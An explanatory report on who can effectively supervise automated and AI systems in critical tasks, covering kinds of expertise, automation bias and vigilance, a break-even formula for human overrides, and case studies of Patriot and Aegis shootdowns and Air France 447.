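# Who can supervise AI in critical tasks: expertise, training and role design in human-machine teams

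## What supervising an automated system requires of a person

Power stations, airliners, missile batteries and hospitals automate part of their work, and usually make a person responsible for watching the machine and correcting its errors. Psychologists and engineers have studied that job for decades, mostly within human factors, the study of how people work with technical equipment. Interest has revived because artificial intelligence (AI) now reads medical images, writes software and drives cars, and because some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight of high-risk systems. The job matters most in critical tasks, where an uncorrected error can kill, injure or cause other serious harm that is hard to reverse.

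There is more agreement that automated systems need a human supervisor than on how specialised that supervisor has to be. The expertise required depends on the job, which consists of several different tasks.

### The team and the loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a hospital runs an AI tool on CT scans of the head (cross-sectional X-ray images) to look for acute haemorrhage, or fresh bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of bleeding. A radiologist reviews the flags, reads the images and decides what happens to the patient. If both the tool and the radiologist miss a bleed, treatment comes late or not at all.

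The radiologist and the tool form a human-machine team, which is one or more people and one or more automated systems that depend on each other to complete a task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers "supertool" or "active appliance" to "teammate", arguing that "teammate" promises more than designers can deliver and blurs who is in charge. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) keeps the word "team", arguing that it does not imply equal authority or ability. The report concludes that such a team will outperform its members working alone only if the people in it can predict the system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make good decisions based on its output, and control it in time.

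In supervisory control, the machine acts by itself while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. What happens when the person does nothing matters a great deal. If the hospital requires the radiologist to sign every report before it counts, she is "in the loop", and a scan she has not looked at waits. She is "on the loop" if the tool instead releases its "no bleeding" results on its own and she can recall any of them, so each result stands unless she acts. Patriot air-defence batteries, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, can also run with the operator on the loop, but the operator may have only seconds to intervene where the radiologist might have an hour.

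### Three kinds of expertise

The radiologist brings domain expertise, which is skill in the task itself. She can find a bleed on a scan without any tool. System knowledge means knowing how this particular tool works, where it fails and what each of its modes does. An engineer at the manufacturer may know that the tool does badly on images blurred by a moving patient, but be unable to read a scan. A radiologist who joined the hospital last week may read scans well without yet knowing how the tool works or when it fails.

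Nor do the two together make a good supervisor. Picture someone who reads scans well, has studied the tool's weak points, and at the end of a long shift agrees with everything on the screen. She lacks oversight skill, the practised ability to notice a machine's errors, weigh its output and intervene in time. (It can exist without much of the other two, up to a point. A shift manager may sense that a run of outputs looks odd and halt the tool without being able to say what the right answers were.)

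The National Academies committee adopts an older distinction from team research between taskwork and teamwork. Taskwork covers the procedures of a job and the capabilities and limits of its equipment, so it combines domain expertise with system knowledge. For supervising AI, it is better to separate them, because different people tend to hold them. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example, front-line controllers have deep expertise in traffic, weather and aircraft, plus some training on the AI system's known limitations, while their supervisors have expertise in how the system behaves across many sectors. Specialisation is therefore a mixture of the two, and asking for "an expert" doesn't specify how much of each is needed.

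### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of why the mixture is hard to maintain. She wrote mainly about chemical and power plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument runs in steps, each fairly modest by itself.

Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify, which are mostly the routine parts. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks. In practice, these are watching the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it fails.

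Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moving a process to a new level makes few adjustments and reaches the target smoothly, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the output swing back and forth. A once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may also overcorrect, and he cannot easily tell whether the fault or his own adjustments are causing the swings.

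Knowledge also fades without use. People quickly recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, which they can't do in a classroom. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

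These problems matter most when the operator has to take over, which normally happens because something has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but has neither.

If a computer controls a process because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can, no person can check its decisions one by one as it makes them. The operator can at best judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgment was inadequate to begin with, it is unclear by what standard. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person, because operators no longer learn the skills by doing the work.

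She recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that isn't possible. Simulator training should teach general strategies, because unforeseen faults can't be simulated. When a failure develops within seconds, the response should be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued that the plant should not be built.

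Bainbridge argues from examples and reports no new experiment. Some of her evidence is anecdotal, such as the plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Later research supports at least one part of her argument. The National Academies committee cites experiments in which alternating manual and automatic control kept people more engaged and helped them retain skills. The argument applies only to the extent that the machine removes practice, a condition readers sometimes overlook. A radiologist who still reads every scan before looking at the tool's output loses little skill. One who sees only the scans the tool has flagged will gradually lose skill, like the operator with the swinging needle, and her successor, who never read a thousand ordinary scans, starts without it. Bainbridge had such successors in mind when she worried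 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators.

### Three ways to miss an error

Deskilling takes years, but even a fully skilled supervisor can fail on any given day. Researchers distinguish at least three mechanisms behind this second kind of failure.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. For example, the radiologist sees a faint bright rim on the scan, the tool gives a bleeding probability of 2%, and she decides that the rim is nothing. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on this bias and found it in novices and experts, in individuals and in teams. A later experiment with mammograms found it in radiologists at every level of experience. The 2010 review also concluded that training and instructions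 do not prevent automation bias. That weakens the case for treating oversight as a trainable skill, though training might still reduce the bias. The review ties complacency, a closely related failure, to conditions in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and an employer can change those conditions without retraining anybody.

Anyone who watches for rare events becomes less vigilant over time, whether or not a machine is advising them. In the first major laboratory studies, which Norman Mackworth began to publish in 1948, people became less likely to detect a brief target the longer they watched (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when watching a source on which very little happens. Researchers have disputed what exactly declines.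 *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, a study of 99 young adults, compared the first and last blocks of a visual watch and found evidence for three changes at once: people became more reluctant to report a target, they became worse at telling targets from non-targets, and their attention sometimes lapsed altogether. The participants were a convenience sample doing a laboratory task, so the relative size of these changes may well differ in a control room.

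Situation awareness is an up-to-date grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A supervisor can lose it even while alert and distrustful of the machine. For example, if the tool crashes with forty scans in the queue, several of them already sorted by urgency, a radiologist might notice at once but not know which patients the tool had moved down the list, or why. The National Academies committee attributes such out-of-the-loop problems to poor monitoring, misplaced trust, systems that give little feedback about what they are doing, and the low engagement that comes with high levels of automation.

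These mechanisms overlap, since attention plays a part in all of them and poor vigilance can lead to poor situation awareness. Separating them is useful because their remedies differ. Shorter watches help a tired observer but not a rested one who defers to the screen. A display that explains what the machine has been doing helps with the crash at three in the morning, but the National Academies committee points out that it helps only once the person is already looking at it.

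### What oversight is for, and who does it

Gaube and colleagues, twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, built their framework on discussions at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harms less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, a clinician who happens to be in the room does not count as an overseer; someone has to assign the role, train the person for it and give it a place in the organisation.

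Effective oversight can mean three things, in rising order of difficulty. In handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, and needs enough situation awareness to do so safely. Error detection is harder because the system keeps running with no sign of a fault, so the person must spot the bad output and decide whether to override it. The hardest is synergy, in which the person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that the two together outperform either alone. In pooled experiments, human-AI pairs have not, on average, achieved this.

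Handover and synergy require people with different skills. For handover, the radiologist needs the ordinary domain expertise to read scans unaided. For synergy, she also needs a good sense of when the tool is more likely to be right than she is.

The framework also divides oversight into layers. Real-time oversight acts on single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's AI-generated report. Systemic oversight covers many outputs together. For example, a designer might notice accuracy drifting over several months and retrain the model. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts, as when a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to order such retraining. Information passes between the layers, and one person may have roles in more than one.

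If someone else handles systemic oversight well, the radiologist doesn't need to understand model drift. She needs to recognise that something is wrong and know whom to tell. But splitting the job can leave gaps. In a hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the matter to the other. They tested their framework by filling in a template for four such cases, which can reveal a poorly defined role but doesn't measure how many errors a well-defined one would catch.

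### When a supervisor improves on the machine

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an observer has to pick out signals (here, wrong outputs) from non-signals (right outputs) and can err by missing a signal or by seeing one that isn't there. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Let *d* be the supervisor's detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, and *f* her false override rate, the share of right outputs that she overturns.

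Take 1,000 scans and a tool with 90% accuracy. It gets 900 right and 100 wrong. A supervisor with *d* = 60% and *f* = 5% repairs 60 of the wrong ones and spoils 45 of the right ones. The team ends with 915 correct, a gain of 15. In general, the final answer is correct either because the machine was right and she left it alone, or because it was wrong and she fixed it, so joint accuracy is

J = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

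The supervisor improves on the machine alone when J is greater than *a*. Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves (1 − a)d > af: the repairs must outnumber the spoilt answers. For any supervisor who sometimes overturns a right output, that rearranges to

d/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the machine's odds of being right, which are 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99%. The same radiologist's ratio is 60 to 5, or 12, which is above 9 but far below 99.

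| Machine's accuracy | Break-even d/f | Highest f that breaks even if d = 60% | Joint accuracy if d = 60%, f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% | 91.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.2% | 93.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% | 94.7% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.06% | 95.0% |

The new tool, which is 99% accurate, makes only ten errors in 1,000 scans. The person supervising it corrects six of them but also changes about fifty right answers to wrong ones. The team is more accurate than it was with the old tool, but less accurate than the new tool alone.

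She could intervene less often, but she would then catch far fewer errors. The standard model of signal detection can be used to estimate how many. In this model, each output looks more or less wrong to her, wrong outputs look worse on average, and she overrides any output that looks wrong enough to pass some threshold. Her impressions of right and wrong outputs form two overlapping bell curves, and the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, measures how well she discriminates. For *d* = 60% and *f* = 5%, the distance is about 1.9. If she keeps that ability and raises her threshold until she just breaks even with the 99% tool, her detection rate drops to roughly 14%. At her best threshold, she catches about 7% of the errors, for a net gain of one scan in 3,000. To catch 60% and still break even, she would need a distance of about 2.8. A better machine can therefore need a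 more discriminating supervisor, because it gives so many right answers that even a small rate of mistaken overrides can outweigh the errors she corrects.

The calculation also shows why domain expertise alone may not be enough. If a radiologist always substitutes her own reading for the tool's, their joint accuracy equals hers, so she improves on the tool only if she is the more accurate reader. A less accurate radiologist can still improve on the tool, but only by overriding it selectively, in cases where she is more likely than the tool to be right.

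Detection rate alone is a poor measure of a supervisor, because a person can score highly by overriding everything. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the corresponding point about vigilance research, where the usual measures obscure response bias, the observer's general readiness to report a signal.

So far every error has cost the same, which is rarely true in a critical task. Let *B* be the average harm that she averts by putting a wrong output right, and *C* the average harm that she causes by overturning a right one. Supervision then pays when

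d/f > (a/(1 − a)) × (C/B)

If a missed bleed does twenty times the harm of an unnecessary second look, the ratio a supervisor needs to improve on the 99% tool falls from 99 to about 5, so the radiologist, with her ratio of 12, is worth having. Much of the case for human supervisors in critical work depends on this difference in harm. The case holds only if her mistaken overrides lead to unnecessary second looks. When she dismisses a correct warning, she causes a missed bleed.

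The formula assumes that every output is plainly right or wrong, that she reviews all of them, and that her time costs nothing. When she is on the loop, her detection rate is zero for any output she never looks at. The formula also assumes that the tool is equally accurate across all outputs, which can mislead. A tool might be right about 99.5% of the scans it clears and 60% of those it flags. On accuracy alone, the break-even ratio is 199 for the first group and 1.5 for the second, so the same person may make results worse when reviewing cleared scans and much better when reviewing flagged ones.

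The most doubtful assumption is that *d* and *f* stay the same when *a* changes. The National Academies committee reports a pattern known as the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves results while it works but may worsen them when it fails, because people have come to depend on it. A supervisor who faces one error a week will probably catch a smaller share of errors than one who faces ten a day. She may also overturn fewer correct answers, so the net effect has to be measured.

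The better the machine gets, the harder it is to measure how well a person catches its errors. If a tool that is right 99% of the time makes ten errors in a trial of 1,000 scans and the radiologist catches six, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A hospital could plant extra errors to get a more precise estimate. But Bainbridge considered artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, and advised against it because they would stop trusting the system.

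## Air defence crews: the Patriot and Aegis systems

The US Army and several allies use Patriot, a ground-based system, to shoot down aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. It entered service in 1984 and was one of the first American weapons that could fire with little direct human oversight. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Both times the computer had misclassified the aircraft as a missile, and nobody stopped the engagement.

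### How Patriot finds and engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where the operators sit. The radar detects an object and follows it as a "track", which the operators or the computer must identify. They can use its position, speed and electronic emissions, and its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. After launch, the missile flies towards an intercept point that the computer has calculated in advance, receives corrections by radio, and tracks the target with its own radar in the final stage of flight. The operators can abort the missile in flight.

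*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two separate steps that the crew can automate. The first is identification, in which either an operator or the computer labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile. The second is engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out and ranks the threatening tracks, but an operator must authorise any launch, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator halts it, so the operator is on the loop.

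Because the steps are separate, semi-automatic mode may involve less human judgment than its name suggests. If the computer has labelled a track as an incoming missile and the operator has no other information about it, they can only accept or reject the label.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and saw the Army come to rely on its automatic mode. He writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system that briefly defended against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, in a war where commanders would tolerate almost any risk. Patriot operates lower, in cluttered airspace where ambiguous tracks are much more common. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they handle unusual situations unreliably, and complains that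 automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for people to direct each step. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot hit, but the Army was confident in the system after the war. By 2002, its manual made automatic engagement the default.

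### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* concluded that the battery had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The battery's crew therefore believed they were the target. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that they had followed their rules for self-defence.

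The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably already lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working, as FlightGlobal (2004) reported from the inquiry. The investigators also blamed Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery, and could not see the wider airspace picture.

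They had about one minute to decide, in the inquiry's words as Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, quotes them. (A figure of less than ten seconds also circulates. ARI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes it from Hawley, but his paper contains no such figure.)

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

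After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. Hawley describes how they had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, interference between radars created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare, but only the standby setting was stopping the batteries from firing automatically at ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18. The missile destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

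Hawley could not say whether the director had never known that the order would cause a launch or had forgotten it under pressure. Either way, he lacked narrow knowledge of how the system would respond to a familiar order under an arrangement that was only days old. Skill in air defence would not have given him that knowledge. An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and blamed hindsight, since in both shootdowns the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

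### Conflicting accounts

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its account, the British one and the two later analyses differ on the number of incidents and on who or what decided to fire.

| Account | Friendly-fire incidents | Engagements | Control mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | 3, including the F-16's attack | 9, all against real missiles | "Largely automatic" protocol |
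| Ministry of Defence | The Tornado only | No total | Crew had about a minute to decide |
| Hawley | 2 | 11 | Automatic |
| Kahn and colleagues | 3, including the F-16's attack | No total | Semi-automatic in some incidents |

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, made up of nine real Iraqi ballistic missiles and the two aircraft, although he loosely calls all of them ballistic missile engagements. Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements, apparently by including the F-16 as well. Patriot launched nothing in that incident, so Hawley's count is better for judging how crews supervised its fire.

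By that count, nearly one engagement in five hit a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the two losses come to about one per 20,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, a large share of a classifier's alarms can be false even if it rarely errs.

This ought to have made human supervision worthwhile. Nine of the 11 engagements were correct, so by the break-even formula in the previous section, a crew improves on the machine if it is more than 4.5 times as likely to halt a mistaken engagement as a correct one. That threshold is modest if both errors do equal harm, but halting a correct engagement lets a missile through. In 1991 a Scud that Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia, whereas the two mistaken engagements of 2003 killed an average of 1.5 people. If every missile that got through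 did as much harm as that Scud, the break-even ratio would rise from 4.5 to 84. Few missiles would do that much harm, and 11 engagements is a small sample that leaves out any false alarm a crew rejected. Still, the calculation shows why an officer might reasonably want crews to fire when in doubt.

The disagreement about whether the systems fired automatically or with an operator's approval is harder to resolve. Hawley describes the F/A-18 launch as automatic. Brookings cites a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation, in which an operator approved the system's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny" of the information he had. The two accounts conflict unless they describe different people at different steps. For the Tornado, a minute "to decide whether to engage" suggests that someone had to approve the shot, but it could also mean that the crew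 had a minute to veto it. FlightGlobal reported that this battery was in "autonomous mode", but apparently meant that it was working without its link to headquarters. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary doesn't give the mode for each incident.

### Training after the Gulf War

In an unpublished 1992 paper on automation in air defence, Hawley had warned the Army that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble. In 2004 the general in charge at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley led the work that followed.

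Hawley found that the Army moved in the wrong direction after 1991 by staffing Patriot with less experienced crews and giving them less individual and crew training. The training aimed to certify people for the operational rotation and measured readiness by how well they carried out set procedures. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised this emphasis on "rote drills". Drills teach operators to take the right steps once a track has a label, but give them no practice in judging whether the label is plausible. Routine personnel moves then took operators out of hands-on jobs before they became proficient. Hawley gives no figures for hours of training or length of service, so it is hard to judge how large the cuts were.

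The Army also taught crews to trust the machine. The Defense Science Board confirms this and explains it as a policy suited to the heavy missile attacks that planners expected. Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, notes that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the fault remained and operators did not learn about it in training. This omission was particularly damaging because a crew who knew of the fault would have had a specific reason to doubt the label on the Tornado.

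Ding thinks that more experienced operators could not have reduced the risk by much, because the IFF failures left them with too little time and information to overrule the computer. He puts more of the blame on a development process in which soldiers tried out the system only after its design had become too expensive to change. The Army Research Laboratory set out to study operators' alertness but ended by warning against blaming them too much, which supports Ding to some extent. The Defense Science Board's list of failings also began with IFF, which had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, followed by the weak links between air defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". If the crew had known about the fault, they might have held fire, but only if they were willing to risk their own lives on a doubt they could not check.

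### Can anyone be adequately trained?

Hawley's best-known claim is that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". (Kahn and colleagues narrow this to a *semi-automatic* system when they quote him.) In the previous section's terms, such a crew has a detection rate of zero, so the team is exactly as accurate as the machine.

The two shootdowns fit the claim, since nobody stopped either. If an operator did approve one of them in semi-automatic mode, that case fits even better, because the system would not have fired if he had done nothing. But two cases can't establish a rate, so testing the claim would require knowing how many false alarms Patriot crews rejected during the war and how often well-trained crews let similar ones through. If well-trained crews did no better, the training would not be what made the system automatic in practice.

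Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for supervising a system that runs almost by itself, because people are so poor at staying vigilant and maintaining the situation awareness they need to intervene. He writes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation".

This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about the training cuts. If no training is adequate, every crew makes the system automatic in practice, and the cuts can't have mattered much. Yet he still wants longer training built on "tough cases" that extend an operator's understanding of the system, and he wants crews to learn from experience when they can trust the system. He probably means that training makes a crew more likely to catch an error but never makes them reliable. That would make the two positions compatible, but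 it is a weaker claim than the famous sentence.

Events after 2003 don't settle whether better training would prevent such errors. The Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its courses and taught operators how to query the system about its classifications, but similar errors recurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not go as planned. That might reflect a human limit that no course can overcome. But Hawley also reports that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and was still moving people on too early, so the training he was asking for had not been tried.

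### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis, a combat system for warships, automates much the same functions. Its crew can set it to query a track's IFF, assign the track an identity and alert them to threats, which they then engage manually. In its most automatic setting, it fires at tracks that meet preset criteria unless someone halts it.

The Navy uses these functions differently. Kahn and colleagues report that several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, help identify a track and can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Under a 1991 Navy training manual they quote, crews should be aware that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and should get as many aircraft as possible to a contact that doesn't respond. They conclude that the Navy organised itself to favour human decisions and the Army to favour the machine's.

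However, the manual also requires the crew to assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. Once time runs out, therefore, the crew's distrust of the equipment does little to protect an innocent aircraft.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz. Its crew took an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. They had about four minutes between its appearance on the radar and the decision to fire. The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, which showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The crew reported that it was descending towards them. (Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had also identified it as civilian, but in Ding's account of the official findings the correct data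 concerned its altitude.)

The crew had reason to expect an attack, since intelligence had warned of one that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. Congressional and Navy investigators attributed the misreading to "scenario fulfilment", which means unconsciously distorting evidence to fit what one expects.

Later analysts paid more attention to the Aegis displays, which showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to work that out in their heads or on paper by comparing readings taken at different times. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of the rate of change. The crew may also have been reading data for the wrong aircraft. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track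 number, then matched the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. When someone asked for an update on the old number, the answer would have described the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Alternatively, an operator may have misread falling range as falling altitude.

The data were therefore correct, but the crew could easily misread them in combat. Stress and poor displays probably made each other worse. Inexperience with the system may have contributed too. *Newsweek* reported that one tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. Ding thinks even the best-trained crew could have struggled.

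### What the comparison can show about training

In Iraq, people let the Patriot system's error stand, whereas the Vincennes crew replaced a correct Aegis reading with a wrong one. Giving a crew more control helps prevent the first kind of error but creates more opportunity for the second. Adding people does not necessarily help, since they may repeat one another's mistakes, and several of the Vincennes crew wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending.

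The three shootdowns don't show that one service trained its crews better than the other. The Army and the Navy differed in staffing, doctrine and training, and their crews faced different threats, with about a minute to decide in one case and four in the other. A fair comparison would need error rates, which these incidents don't provide. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it can't show what that crew had learned.

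The comparison shows that organisations can build quite different supervising roles around similar machines. It also suggests that the expertise easiest to overlook is knowledge of what the system does by itself. The tactical director needed to know that readying a launcher would fire it, and the Vincennes crew, if Dotterway is right, needed to know that a track number had changed. Training can teach such details, but a display can show them when they matter, and Ding argues that Aegis should have alerted its operators when it renumbered a track.

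### Changes since 2003

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force's first remedy was to withdraw Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army later added more oversight to the steps that lead to a launch and accepted that the system is not always right, which Hawley considers the most important change.

Under a later Army manual described by Brookings, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". They may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The manual-mode rule would not have applied to either shootdown, because it protects an aircraft only if the system identifies it as one. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile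 where there was only an F/A-18, so both engagements fell into the categories that crews still usually engage in automatic mode.

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 sets general US policy on autonomous weapons, and an ARI paper still treated it as current in April 2026. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. How much training they need to exercise that judgment is a separate question. According to Hawley, nobody clearly defined an earlier requirement for "positive human control" of air defence systems, and developers considered it met as long as somebody was sitting at the console.

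ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for defensive systems that must respond faster. It acknowledges that operators also need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and a command culture in which they are expected to question it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, twelve times the proposed minimum, and Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles would probably fall under the exemption.

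## Airline pilots: licences, simulators and hand-flying

Hawley complained that the Army moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Airlines, by contrast, keep each pilot on one type of aircraft for years and test them on it at least once a year, because the law requires it. Few other supervisors of automation hold such demanding qualifications, so when a licensed crew fails to take over in time, it raises the question of what the licence did not cover.

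### Qualifying on one aircraft type

An airline pilot needs a licence, which certifies general flying skill, and a type rating, which covers one aircraft type and its close variants. In the United States, most airline co-pilots need 1,500 flying hours to get the licence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also allows a multi-crew pilot licence, which takes about 240 hours, many of them in a simulator. To earn a type rating, a pilot takes a course on the aircraft's systems, trains in a full-flight simulator and passes a test.

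The licence therefore mostly certifies domain expertise, and the rating mostly certifies system knowledge. No separate certificate covers oversight skill, though examiners see some of it in the simulator.

In the European Union, a type rating lapses after a year unless the pilot passes another check, and airlines normally run their own check every six months. Pilots use these sessions to practise emergencies too dangerous to stage in flight, such as an engine failure on take-off. They must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. This rule guarantees very little hand-flying, because a pilot can switch off the autopilot shortly before touchdown and still meet it.

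Two pilots share the work of each flight. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or by instructing the autopilot. The pilot monitoring handles the radio, watches the instruments and speaks up if something looks wrong. When the autopilot is on, both pilots supervise it, and the pilot monitoring also supervises the pilot flying.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. The two co-pilots at the controls had about 2,900 and 6,500 flying hours.

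Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure an aircraft's airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight-control computers also switched from their normal mode, which prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to a more basic mode without that protection. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

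The procedure for unreliable airspeed is to hold a set nose angle and engine power. Instead, the pilot flying pulled back on his sidestick, and the aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The probes were working again within about a minute. By then the aircraft was stalling, and the pilot flying mostly kept pulling back. His colleague briefly took control, but the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so.

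The stall was hard to recognise from the cockpit. The measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data on the wings' angle to the airflow and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning returned, as if lowering the nose had been a mistake. No instrument displayed the angle. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he didn't work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

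The 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that neither co-pilot had any high-altitude training in hand-flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. In the thin air at 35,000 feet, an aircraft responds differently to the controls and has less margin before it stalls. The investigators also thought surprise had broken down cooperation between the two pilots. They recommended regular exercises in manual handling and stall recovery, including at high altitude, and American and European regulators later made such training compulsory.

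The Flight 447 accident was the kind of failed handover that Bainbridge had described, but lack of practice doesn't fully explain it. The BEA reviewed more than a dozen other cases in which Airbus crews lost their speed readings in cruise. Those crews kept control, although few carried out the procedure properly. The gap in training was probably widespread, and on Flight 447 it combined with a startled pilot and a misleading warning.

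### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both crashes, the automation was acting on false data, and the pilots had to work out how to stop it.

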